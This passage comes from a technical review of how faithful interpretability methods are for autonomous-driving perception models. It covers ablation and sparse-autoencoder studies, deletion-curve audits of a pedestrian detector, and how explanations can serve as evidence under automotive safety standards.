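| Decoder cross-attention | gIoU −26, F1 stable at lower levels | Similar gIoU loss, F1 unaffected | gIoU falls, F1 rises |
| Decoder self-attention | Almost no loss | Almost no loss | More effect than in the other two |
| Query embeddings | gIoU −9, F1 about −5 | Similar loss, but about −6 with only 5% removed | Minimal effect |

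DETR was the most fragile and DINO the most resilient. Hütten and colleagues credit the "look forward twice" rule with spreading knowledge across DINO's blocks. This is plausible, but DINO differs from DETR in several other ways, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Training DINO with and without the rule, then damaging both versions, would isolate the rule's effect.

Hütten and colleagues removed weights at random, so their results do not test any ranking of units. The results are also averaged over classes, weighted by how often each class occurs. As with class-selective units in classifiers, a stable average can hide a serious drop in performance on a rare class. They leave a closer analysis of classes to future work.

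### Why a small effect can mislead

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses the term "overdetermination" for the redundancy that Leavitt and Morcos warned about, and argues that removing one part at a time systematically misses causes that can substitute for each other.

Removing 30% of the cross-attention weights in any one decoder block of Deformable DETR had little effect, but damaging all six blocks together made the predicted boxes much worse. An analyst who tested only single blocks might have concluded that none of them mattered.

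Random removal has the same weakness. If any one of five groups of weights is enough to recognise a leg, removing 30% of all groups at random eliminates all five in about 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of draws. The chance of this happening at least once in 100 draws is only about one in five. Testing every combination is also unrealistic, since 256 units form 32,640 pairs and 2.8 million triples.

Other parts of the model may also respond to the removal. In a language model, *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer was removed, a later one had a larger effect and partly made up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this self-repair as the difference between the expected and actual drop in output. If a component contributes 0.5 to an output but removing it lowers the output by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

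Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer a different explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. In four language models, they found components that oppose a stronger one even when the network is intact. Suppose a leg unit adds 2.0 to the pedestrian logit and a later unit subtracts a quarter of that amount. Removing the leg unit also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by 1.5 instead of 2.0, although no backup has taken over. Of the 81 downstream components they tested, 68 responded in proportion to the upstream signal, 52 by opposing it and 16 by reinforcing it.

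An assessor would want to know which explanation applies, because a true backup could preserve a detection when one feature fails, whereas a component that only stops subtracting provides no additional evidence of a pedestrian. Hütten and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish the two in a detector.

They provide stronger evidence that one part of DINO, its learned content queries, is dispensable. Setting all of these queries to zero raised the gIoU by 0.03 points and the F1 score by 1.15. Before this change, 58% of the values in the queries were already close to zero, compared with about 4% in the other two detectors. They then retrained DINO with the content queries fixed at zero. Its gIoU was 81.1%, compared with 81.6% for a normally trained version, and its F1 score was slightly higher.

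The value that replaces a unit's activation also affects the result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compared setting neurons in language models to zero with giving them values from other inputs, and the two tests gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. A unit may rarely take the value zero in normal use, so some of the damage may come from the network's unusual state rather than from the missing information.

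### Sparse autoencoders and the aircraft study

Polysemantic units make removal tests harder to interpret, because zeroing a unit that responds to legs and wheels removes both. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that CODEC used to find its modes, can also be trained on activations to separate the two. It rewrites a layer's activations x as a longer list of features z, most of which are zero for any given input, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

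z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Training minimises the difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the size of the features. The penalty pushes most features to zero. Ideally, legs and wheels then have separate features. An analyst can set one feature to zero, rebuild the activations and run the rest of the network on them. Mueller considers zeroing a feature more defensible than zeroing an ordinary unit, because a sparse feature is usually zero.

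*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) tested this on a classifier that distinguishes 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The classifier's last feature stage has 768 channels on a 7 × 7 grid. The autoencoder rewrote the 768 values at each location as 8,192 features and preserved 99.8% of the variance in the activations.

Sharma inspected the features with the strongest activations and picked eight that looked meaningful, including ones for landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. None matched a single part exactly. For example, a feature for the Boeing 737's rear landing gear was sometimes active near the engines.

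For each feature, Sharma took the 50 image patches that activated it most. One test set the feature to zero, either at that patch's location or across the whole grid. The other blurred the matching patch in the photograph, either alone or with its neighbours. The table shows the averages over the eight features.

| Intervention | Fall in the true class's logit | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
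| Feature set to zero at one location | 0.007 | 0% |
| Feature set to zero at all 49 locations | 0.098 | 0% |
| Random feature set to zero at all 49 locations | 0.000 | 0% |
| Matching patch blurred | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Matching 3 × 3 region blurred | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Random 3 × 3 region blurred | 1.074 | 4.5% |

Blurring the matching 3 × 3 region lowered the logit about 46 times as much as removing the feature everywhere. The features therefore point to regions that matter to the classifier, but none of the eight determines the outcome. Removing even the most influential one, for the wing and engine area of the Boeing 747, lowered the logit by only 0.237.

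The two interventions differ greatly in scale. A 3 × 3 region covers up to 18% of the image, and blurring it disturbs every feature active there, while the other test removes one feature out of 8,192. Several features may also represent the same landing gear, so removing one can understate how much the landing gear matters. Sharma acknowledges this and suggests removing groups of related features.

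The random controls are also fairly easy to beat. A random feature is probably already inactive in the image, so setting it to zero would change nothing. A random region may show mostly sky. Fairer controls would be an equally active feature and another region on the aircraft.

### Learned features in driving models

Several researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to end-to-end driving models, which turn camera images directly into a planned path. These models don't return a list of detected objects, so the results concern driving decisions rather than missed pedestrians.

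In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) studied two such models, GTRS and iPad, which score many candidate paths and choose the best. They placed the autoencoder just before the scoring stage and ranked its features by relevance to the chosen path. This ranking differed considerably from a ranking by activation. In one scene, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was strongly active but counted against the chosen path, which went straight.

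In GTRS, setting three features that seemed harmful to zero raised the model's overall driving score from 0.496 to 0.593, above the 0.524 it had achieved without the autoencoder. Its score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 0.918 to 0.972, but its score for progress along the route fell from 0.638 to 0.538.

So a few features can matter a great deal, unlike in the aircraft study. One reason may be that Motzkus and Bernhard removed three related features together, from a set of only 256. But they do not report the effect of removing three random features, so it is unclear whether they corrected a specific mistake or just made the car more cautious.

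Removing iPad's rear camera changed none of the feature activations, so the model apparently did not use that camera. No ranking of features would reveal this gap.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, tested whether features that respond to a hazard also make the car brake. They edited street images to turn green lights red or add stop signs and pedestrians, and recorded which features changed. They then amplified each of those features directly and measured the effect on braking. The two effects had the same direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance, and their correlation was only 0.172. A feature that responds to an added pedestrian may therefore have little effect on braking.

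Single features may be too small a unit for this purpose. In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) group related directions into blocks of up to four. They searched three driving models for the features or blocks that best marked the locations of cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights. The average F1 score was 0.24 for features from a standard sparse autoencoder and 0.35 for their blocks, so even the best blocks matched these locations only roughly.

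In two simulated scenes, changing one block prevented a collision. But Tao and colleagues had selected both scenes and searched for changes that worked, and the changes were 2.5 and 10 times as large as the original activations. This shows that changing a block can alter the model's behavior, but not that the model relies on these blocks in normal driving.

### What a list of top features can support

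Suppose 40 features each contribute 0.05 to a pedestrian's logit of 2.0, and their effects add up. Setting any one of them to zero lowers the confidence from 0.881 to 0.875, which would rarely cause a missed detection. Setting all 40 to zero lowers it to 0.5. The top five features would correctly direct the analyst to the pedestrian's legs, but setting those five to zero would lower the confidence only to 0.85.

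A developer could use such a list to claim that the detector draws evidence from the legs, but to claim that it depends on leg features, they would have to remove those features in larger and larger groups and compare the effect with removing equally active features chosen at random. The test should also record changes in the boxes, because damage to DETR's cross-attention made its boxes worse well before it affected the class labels.

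## Testing whether an explanation is faithful: an audit of a pedestrian detector

Researchers most often test an explanation by deleting whatever it ranks highest and measuring how far the detector's score falls. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) applied this test to YOLOv8s, a small YOLO detector, and found that the result depended heavily on the detector's initial confidence in the detection. The audit covered heatmaps, which rank pixels, rather than rankings of hidden units, but the weakness is in the deletion test, which researchers also use on channels.

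### Masks, scores and deletion curves

The audit's main heatmaps come from D-RISE, which Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*. D-RISE needs no access to the network's weights. It covers random parts of the image, runs the detector on each masked version, and scores how well the detector still finds the object. A pixel gets a high value if the score tends to stay high when that pixel is visible.

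Florez-Zela's score for a masked image x is

f(x) = max IoU(b, b₀) · s,

where b₀ is the box to explain, b is any "person" box the detector returns for x, and s is the confidence of b. Suppose one box overlaps b₀ by 0.8 and has a confidence of 0.5, while a neighbour's box overlaps it by 0.1 and has a confidence of 0.9. The products are 0.40 and 0.09, so f(x) is 0.40. If the detector returns no person box, f(x) is 0.

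The score has to include the overlap because street scenes often contain several people. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two people beside a robot arm. A score based only on the class stayed high after one person's most important pixels were deleted, because the detector could still find the other person.

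To test a heatmap, the analyst deletes pixels in order of importance, starting with the most important, and records the detector's score after each step. The area under the resulting deletion curve, divided by the range of deletion, is the curve's average height. If the heatmap gives the highest ranks to the pixels the detector relies on, the curve drops early, so a smaller area means a more faithful heatmap. The insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) used both tests on image classifiers.

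### Six hundred pedestrians

Florez-Zela used a detector trained on COCO and two sets of street video filmed from moving cars, PIE and JAAD, starting with 6,000 labelled pedestrians from each. At a confidence threshold of 0.001, which keeps very weak detections, the detector found 4,386 of the pedestrians in PIE and 4,747 in JAAD. For each dataset, Florez-Zela sorted the detected pedestrians into three equal groups by confidence and took 100 from each group, for a total of 300.

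Each explanation covers a crop three times as wide and high as the pedestrian's box, so the pedestrian fills about a ninth of it. D-RISE used 2,000 random masks per crop. Because another set of masks gives a slightly different heatmap, Florez-Zela repeated the procedure with five random seeds and averaged the results. The masks alone required six million detector runs.

The deletion curve has 25 steps, and deleted pixels turn black. The paper gives the maximum fraction of the crop deleted as 0.5 in the text and 0.3 in the settings table. Either is enough to remove the whole pedestrian, but the average height of a falling curve depends on where it ends, so nobody can reproduce the areas without knowing which value is right.

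In the table, f₀ is the score before any deletion. The last column divides one group average by the other.

| Dataset, confidence group | f₀ | Area under deletion curve | Area / f₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE, low | 0.338 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| PIE, middle | 0.577 | 0.125 | 0.22 |
| PIE, high | 0.742 | 0.200 | 0.27 |
| JAAD, low | 0.229 | 0.039 | 0.17 |
| JAAD, middle | 0.434 | 0.063 | 0.15 |
| JAAD, high | 0.742 | 0.161 | 0.22 |

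The area rises with the starting score, with a rank correlation of 0.70 in PIE, 0.82 in JAAD and 0.76 overall. Explanations for the most confident detections therefore look the least faithful when judged by area alone. Most of this trend across confidence groups disappears in the last column.

### How a weak detection can look well explained

Two invented detections show the problem.

| Share of crop deleted | Detection A | Detection B |
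|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 30% | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Area (average height) | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Area / starting score | 0.44 | 0.85 |

Deleting the top pixels removes seven eighths of A's score but less than a third of B's, so A has the better heatmap. Yet the area under B's deletion curve is half as large, because the curve starts low and can't rise far above zero. If B is the half-hidden pedestrian, an assessor comparing the areas could conclude that the explanation is more reliable for that pedestrian, when it is actually less reliable.

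Dividing by the starting score puts the two in the right order, and Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad describe a deletion measure for detectors that does this. Florez-Zela found the divided version unstable for very weak detections. If the starting score is 0.02, a chance fluctuation of 0.01 changes the result by half. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), a study of classifiers, rescales the average curve using its highest and lowest values. Applied to B, this would hide that the score fell by only 30%.

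*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) reports the same confound in deepfake classifiers. The better classifiers gave fakes a probability close to 1, and a first deletion analysis ranked the classifiers in the opposite order to every other measure. The study then switched to dividing the image into 64 patches, removing each one alone, and computing the rank correlation between the patches' importance and the effects of removing them. The starting probability no longer matters, but removing patches one at a time misses evidence that another patch duplicates.

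Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, score how similar a box is to the original detection, so every curve starts at 1. But their score compares only the proportions of the class probabilities, so it doesn't change if they all fall by half, even though the pedestrian may have dropped below the detection threshold. Their main test covers only detections with a class score above 0.7, the same cutoff Andres and colleagues use. This cutoff reduces the confound by excluding the weak detections that a safety assessor most needs to examine.

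### Comparing detections of equal strength

Florez-Zela corrects for this by comparing only detections with similar starting scores. For scores of 0.2 to 0.4, 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.8, the area was larger in PIE than in JAAD by 0.034, 0.043 and 0.048, respectively. All three differences are statistically significant and fairly large compared with the average area of 0.112 over all 600 pedestrians. The lowest and highest score ranges showed no clear difference.

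The same detector and method therefore gave less faithful heatmaps on one set of streets than on the other. The audit does not establish why. Pedestrian size, occlusion and lighting may differ between the datasets even at equal strength, and the groups were too small to separate these effects. Florez-Zela warns against treating the gaps as safety margins and recommends checking explanations separately for each operating domain.

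The audit repeated the procedure with EigenCAM, which makes a heatmap from a single run of the detector and doesn't target a particular class. Its average area was 0.350, three times that of D-RISE. The area had a correlation of 0.74 with the starting score, so the confound is not limited to D-RISE. EigenCAM's gaps between datasets were not significant after correction for multiple tests, so the difference between PIE and JAAD may depend on the explanation method.

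The audit does not cover missed pedestrians. Even at a threshold of 0.001, the detector returned no sufficiently overlapping box for 27% of the sampled pedestrians in PIE and 21% in JAAD. D-RISE can explain a miss because the analyst can supply the box. When YOLOv3 missed a backpack, Petsiuk and colleagues still got a heatmap that highlighted its straps. But a deletion curve for a missed object starts close to zero, so it can hardly show whether such a heatmap is faithful.

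### The same control for channels

Scores from deleting channels probably need the same control. This is an inference, because Florez-Zela tested only pixels. Dreyer and colleagues scored their YOLO channel rankings by the area above the deletion curve, so larger was better. Suppose that switching off every channel brings any logit to about 0. A logit of 4 then falls four times as far as a logit of 1, and an equally good ranking can score four times as high. Strong detections would then look better explained, the reverse of the audit's result.

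This problem doesn't affect Dreyer and colleagues' comparison of attribution methods, since every method ranked channels for the same 100 predictions. Comparing scores between two detectors, or between visible and half-hidden pedestrians, would require matching the starting logits first.

### Black pixels and unnatural activations

Deletion also creates images that no camera would record. A pedestrian whose torso is blacked out may get a low score because the torso is missing or because the detector's training images contained no such blacked-out regions.

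In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared over 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, replacing the deleted pixels with black, noise, local averages and other fillings. The deletion ranking of the methods changed with the filling. They prove that this can happen even in a linear model. Setting a pixel to zero removes its weight times its value from the output, which favours methods that multiply the gradient by the input, whereas the effect of added noise depends only on the weight, which favours the plain gradient.

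Insertion rankings were more stable, but this doesn't make them more trustworthy, because the stability arose from insertion starting with an empty image and getting 80% of its score from images very unlike natural ones. Fillings that removed more information also made the images less natural. Picard and colleagues designed a filling that improves this trade-off, but it has to fit the particular network.

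Florez-Zela filled the patches with black in both datasets. A black patch changes an image of a bright street more than an image of a dark street, so the fill color could explain part of the gap between PIE and JAAD. Repeating the audit with blurred patches would test this.

Setting a channel to zero raises the same difficulty inside the network. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) replaced the activations of randomly chosen neurons in two language models. Using each neuron's most common value did the least damage, followed by its mean, then zero, then random values, which did by far the most. A steep fall in performance after deletion therefore proves only that the network is sensitive to that particular change.

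### Removing evidence or keeping only that evidence

Deletion and insertion tests can disagree even when the removed regions are filled in perfectly. For example, a detector might give a pedestrian a score of 0.9 if either the head or the legs are visible. An explanation that includes only the head passes the insertion test for sufficiency, because the head alone is enough for a score of 0.9, but it fails the deletion test, because the legs keep the score at 0.9 after the head is removed.

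Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that an auditor has to choose, and justify, what "faithful" means in terms of what the explanation claims about the model, which altered inputs bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. Their case study concerns letters that explain refused loans, but these choices matter just as much in practice for a pedestrian partly hidden behind a car. An assessor needs to keep only the visible leg to test whether it is enough for a detection, but remove the leg to test whether the detector can do without it.

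### Randomising the weights

A heatmap can look convincing but have little to do with what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this by replacing the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones and computing the heatmaps again, and by training classifiers on shuffled labels. Some popular methods still gave similar maps, much as an edge detector outlines the objects in a photograph without any training.

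In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) extended the weight test to three detectors trained on COCO. They used guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a smoothed version of each, and judged by eye how much the maps changed. EfficientDet-D0 got the top score of 7 with all four methods, and SSD got 5. Faster R-CNN scored 5 with integrated gradients but only 1 with guided backpropagation, because a checkerboard pattern remained even when every weight was random.

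Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the explanation method. This is a useful warning against trusting a method because it passed on another network, but the evidence is thin, since it comes from only 15 images and four closely related methods. They are also inconsistent, writing in one passage that every method passes the weight test but describing Faster R-CNN and SSD as problem cases in the conclusion. They ran the test with random labels only on an SSD trained on sonar images of marine debris, so it can't support the claim that EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests.

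D-RISE passed the weight test in its original study, where random weights made the heatmaps unintelligible. Passing shows that an explanation depends on the trained weights, but not that it ranks the channels in the right order, since a reversed ranking would also pass.

A larger change in the heatmap after randomisation does not mean a better method. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that noise in a heatmap makes the maps before and after randomisation less alike, which improves the score, and recommends using the test only as pass or fail. Even a failure may not be conclusive. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some of the original failures came from the chosen tasks, and guided backpropagation passed their revised test.

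For named units, the equivalent test is to randomise the network, name its units again and check whether the names score worse. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) did this with sparse autoencoders on language models, and several common scores did not always separate the trained networks from the random ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. A list of units with plausible names is therefore weak evidence that the analysis has found what the network learned.

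### Comparing with random units

Switching off 100 channels may damage a detector whichever channels they are, so the damage needs to be compared with the effect of switching off many random sets of the same size. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) identified 140 channels of an image-denoising network that appeared to respond to visual illusions. Switching them off reduced the measured illusion effect by 43.8%, compared with an average reduction of 4.7% for 500 random sets of 140 channels. The results for 95% of the random sets ranged from a 21.4% increase to a 28.2% reduction, so a comparison with only one set could have been badly misleading.

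Beating random sets shows that the chosen units matter more than typical ones. As in the aircraft study, random sets are too easy to beat if their units were inactive, and redundancy can still hide a group's importance.

The order within the list may also be inaccurate. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) tested classifiers that explain their predictions of a bird's species through parts of the image. For an older model, ProtoPNet, removing parts in the claimed order beat a random order by 10.7 percentage points, but the rank correlation between each part's claimed contribution and the effect of removing it was only 0.17. An assessor could use such a list to find some influential parts, but not to decide which of two parts matters more.

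### Checking the names of units

None of these deletion tests shows that a channel called "leg" responds to legs. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 measures for checking whether a unit's name fits, using image classifiers and language models. It gives the example of a unit that is active for two dogs and a cat but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

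| Proposed name | Active images that fit the name | Images fitting the name that activate the unit | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

An analyst who looks only at the images that activate the unit can't tell "pet" from "animal". Naming YOLO channels from their top reference images carries the same risk. An analyst could name a channel for legs "person" because every top image contains a person.

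Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests. They deleted half of a correct concept's labels at random, and separately doubled the number of labels by adding random ones. A sound measure's score should fall in both tests. Only five measures passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, the F1 score and intersection over union. Checking only the most activating images failed the test with added labels for every unit. Plain accuracy also failed, because most images neither contain a rare concept nor activate its unit, and these images dominate the result.

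Correlation did best in a further comparison that included units with a known function, such as the class outputs of a classifier. A good score on one of the five measures is evidence that a unit's name is neither too broad nor too narrow for the test images. It doesn't show that the detector uses the unit, and it doesn't test concepts missing from the images.

Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, measured how often labeled neurons in a scene classifier respond to images that don't contain the labeled concept. A neuron labeled "central reservation" was active in 95.5% of images that showed one and in 85.0% of images that did not. Requiring several neurons to be active together reduced these errors. One "skyscraper" neuron was active in 54.9% of images without a skyscraper, but it and two others were all active in only 29.1%.

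When a concept is rare, most of a neuron's responses can be wrong even if it seldom responds to images without the concept. At a higher threshold, Dalal and colleagues' "buffet" neuron was active in 12.4% of images without a buffet, and they wrongly conclude that a detected buffet is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. If 10 of 1,000 images show a buffet, the neuron responds to at most 10 images with one and about 120 without, so over 90% of its responses are wrong. A "crutch" channel could have the same problem, because few street images contain crutches.

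### Planting a known cue

Researchers seldom know what a detector uses, so they sometimes train one to rely on a feature they have chosen. Petsiuk and colleagues added a coloured dot to a corner of every box around a fire hydrant or stop sign in COCO and trained YOLOv3 on the altered images. Its average precision for the two classes fell by 11% and 13% on normal images, so it had learned to rely on the dots. When a dot on empty background caused a false fire hydrant detection, the D-RISE heatmap highlighted the dot.

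Yamauchi and colleagues ran a harder version of a similar test. They put a square marker beside the objects in 70% of the training images, so the detector learned to use both the marker and the object. In their aeroplane example, D-RISE highlighted only the marker. Their method, VX-CODE, highlighted both because it evaluates image patches in combination with those it has already selected.

This is more independent evidence for VX-CODE than its deletion results. VX-CODE chooses each patch by how much the patch changes the score that the deletion test measures, so it should do well on that test almost by design. On the transformer detector DETR, its area under the deletion curve was 0.053, compared with 0.149 for D-RISE.

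Passing a planted-cue test shows that a method can find a conspicuous cue in a known place. Natural cues such as leg shape are harder to isolate, and the test uses an altered detector rather than the one in the car. Korznikov and colleagues ran a comparable test on units, using artificial data with known features. Three of four types of sparse autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variance. To test a channel ranking, a developer could train a copy of the pedestrian detector with planted markers and check whether the channels that respond to the markers rank at the top.

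## What safety standards and assessors ask of an explanation

A faithful explanation can still be the wrong kind of evidence for a safety case. An assessor who wants to know under what conditions a car will miss a pedestrian learns little from a correct list of five important channels. The main standards for road vehicles describe the evidence a manufacturer has to provide, but mostly do not specify which explanation methods can provide it.

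### Four documents for road vehicles

ISO 26262 (2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and whether the driver could prevent it. A higher rating means stricter rules for development and testing. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) point out in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* that the standard does not mention neural networks. They apply its rating scheme to networks anyway and include a lack of explainability among the sources of risk. In their view, this lack is not directly hazardous, but engineers who can't debug a network may overlook the ways it fails.

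ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, such as when a detector works as designed but misses a pedestrian in dark clothes. Engineers therefore have to look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose such a weakness. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) reports that the standard recommends analysing a model's interpretability, and that developers can use the result as a pass/fail criterion.

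ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) specifically addresses AI in road vehicles. It describes a chain in which a triggering condition activates a weakness, which leads to an AI error that spreads through the system. The safety analysis must identify the errors, faults and weaknesses in this chain. It also covers the completeness and representativeness of training data, and lists explainability as a safety-related property. According to *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025), ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify the safety requirements an AI system must meet.

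AMLAS is guidance from the University of York on building a safety argument for machine learning. It has six stages, from defining the scope to deployment, each with a pattern of argument. Zeller and Schnitzer mention a published example for a pedestrian emergency-braking system. The system was meant for a very narrow set of conditions, but the argument was huge, and it was still unclear whether it was complete.

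An explanation could help engineers find out why a detector missed a pedestrian. It could support a requirement, such as that the detector recognises people by their bodies and not by the pavement under them. It could also expose a gap in the training data, such as a lack of wheelchair users on the road itself.

### Which kinds of explanation count as evidence

Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, asked which kinds of explanation could in principle supply the evidence these four documents require. They derived 19 criteria and assigned them to seven stages of a system's life cycle. To identify hazards, for example, engineers need a directed chain from cause to effect, the size of the effect, control for other factors that could explain the effect, and a list of triggering conditions. To investigate an incident, they need to locate the fault, separate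 its root cause from its symptoms, determine whether the trigger was already known, and update the safety case.

The researchers then scored six methods by the type of output each returns, regardless of implementation quality. One criterion is a directed chain. A causal diagram meets it because it consists of arrows, a counterfactual partly meets it because it shows one path at a time, and a ranked list fails because it has no arrows. The table shows how many of the 19 criteria each method met.

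| Method | What it returns | Satisfied | Partly | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | A diagram of causes and effects, with equations | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | A path from an effect back to its causes | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual | A changed input that would change the output | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | A list of features ranked by estimated Shapley value | 4 | 6 | 9 |
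| Chain-of-causation text | The driving model's written reason for its action | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | A heatmap | 2 | 3 | 14 |

To compare the methods at each stage, Priyadershi and colleagues gave two points for a satisfied criterion and one for a partly satisfied one, and calculated

gap = (best causal score − best non-causal score) / (maximum score).

For hazard identification, the structural causal model scored 8 out of 8 and the best non-causal method, the counterfactual, scored 3, a gap of (8 − 3)/8, or 62.5%. The gap is 50% for both data management and incident investigation. Priyadershi and colleagues conclude that these three stages require a causal method because each gap exceeds their 30% threshold. At the other four stages, the causal methods did not score higher than the non-causal ones. SHAP is admissible for defining safety requirements and for verification, and Grad-CAM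 is admissible only for verification.

The reasoning rests on Judea Pearl's distinction between observing that two things occur together and knowing what happens when someone changes one of them. A method may find that missed pedestrians often wear low-contrast clothing. This doesn't show that the same people would have been detected in brighter clothes, because low contrast may be common at night, when detection is harder anyway.

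The rubric has no column for concept scores or rankings of hidden units. A ranking of units would probably score much like SHAP, since it is also a list without arrows. Switching off the units adds an intervention and an effect size, but it changes a channel rather than the rain or the parked car. To build the whole chain, a developer would have to change the condition in the image, find the units that respond, and show that changing those units alters the detection. Dreyer and colleagues came close with their frisbee experiment, but the channels they switched off accounted for only a small part of the detector's dependence on dogs.

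### How far to trust the rubric

The verdict depends on how one reads the standards. Priyadershi and colleagues interpret clauses that require an analysis of cause and effect as requiring causality in Pearl's strict sense, not just a well-reasoned engineering account. They acknowledge that other readings would lead to criteria less favourable to causal methods. An assessor who accepts a well-reasoned account could accept a ranking together with test results and an expert's analysis.

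The researchers, who all work for the chipmaker NVIDIA, also did the scoring themselves and propose that outside raters repeat it. All three verdicts hold if any single score changes by one step. The data management verdict is the weakest, because two of its three criteria are interpretations of the text. If the causal model scored one point lower on both, the gap would shrink from 50% to 17%, well below the threshold.

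Most importantly, the rubric has no criterion for whether an explanation is correct. A causal diagram with every arrow in the wrong place would still meet the directed-chain criterion. Priyadershi and colleagues' own data show the problem. They applied seven kinds of disturbance, including fog, rain and changes in brightness, to 1,996 driving clips and recorded how one driving model's planned path changed. A simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips showed an effect for all seven, but at the usual settings of their analysis, the fitted causal model found only three.

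SHAP did reasonably well as a screening tool, although the rubric rules it out for finding causes. The researchers examined cases where the path changed by more than a metre but the model's written reason stayed the same. SHAP placed the actual disturbance among its top five features in 52.9% of the matched cases. In one case, it ranked a change in brightness only eighth, although the path had shifted by 32 metres. An assessor can therefore use the rubric to reject a heatmap offered as proof of a cause, but needs other tests before accepting a causal diagram.

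### From a safety requirement to a list of features

Someone has to write down what matters before anyone can check whether an explanation covers it. Suppose a manufacturer requires that a car travelling at 50 km/h in a city must detect a child in its path early enough to stop. If the system takes half a second to react and the car then brakes at 7 m/s², it needs about 21 metres. With a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels, a child 1.1 metres tall at that distance is 1,000 × 1.1 / 21, or about 52 pixels high, so the detector must recognise children that small in the image.

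The other features come from the operational design domain. If the domain includes streets with parked cars, the list must include occlusion, and if it includes night driving, the list must include clothing contrast. A first version might look like this.

| Feature | Values | What an explanation could help to check |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | Standing, walking, crouching, lying, sitting in a wheelchair | Whether the detector depends on an upright outline |
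| Occlusion | None, legs hidden, upper body hidden, only the head visible | Whether the visible parts raise the score |
| Clothing contrast | High, medium, low | Whether the detector depends on a sharp edge around the body |
| Size in the image | 50–100, 100–200, over 200 pixels high | Whether it uses the same body parts at every size |
| Background | Road, pavement, parked cars, shop window | Whether the surroundings raise or lower the score |

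The five features have 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 720 combinations. Some rarely occur, but others are dangerous even though each value is harmless alone. For example, a detector may handle low contrast and hidden legs separately but fail when they occur together.

Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, recommend dividing the operational design domain into many small parts, called micro-ODDs, each with its own requirement, training images and tests. One micro-ODD might be "child half hidden by a parked car, at dusk, in rain". Dividing the domain this way helps with traceability, which is a basic problem for neural networks because engineers cannot trace a requirement to particular weights among millions, as they can to lines of code in ordinary software.

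Thomas and Conrad suggest using explanation methods to find which elements of the network help meet each requirement. An assessor could then trace the requirement "detect a half-hidden child" to a set of channels. They report no experiment, and the approach would have the same problems as channel rankings. Different methods may select different channels, and one channel may serve many requirements, so changing it to meet one requirement could make the network fail another.

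### Schwalbe's template for a safety argument

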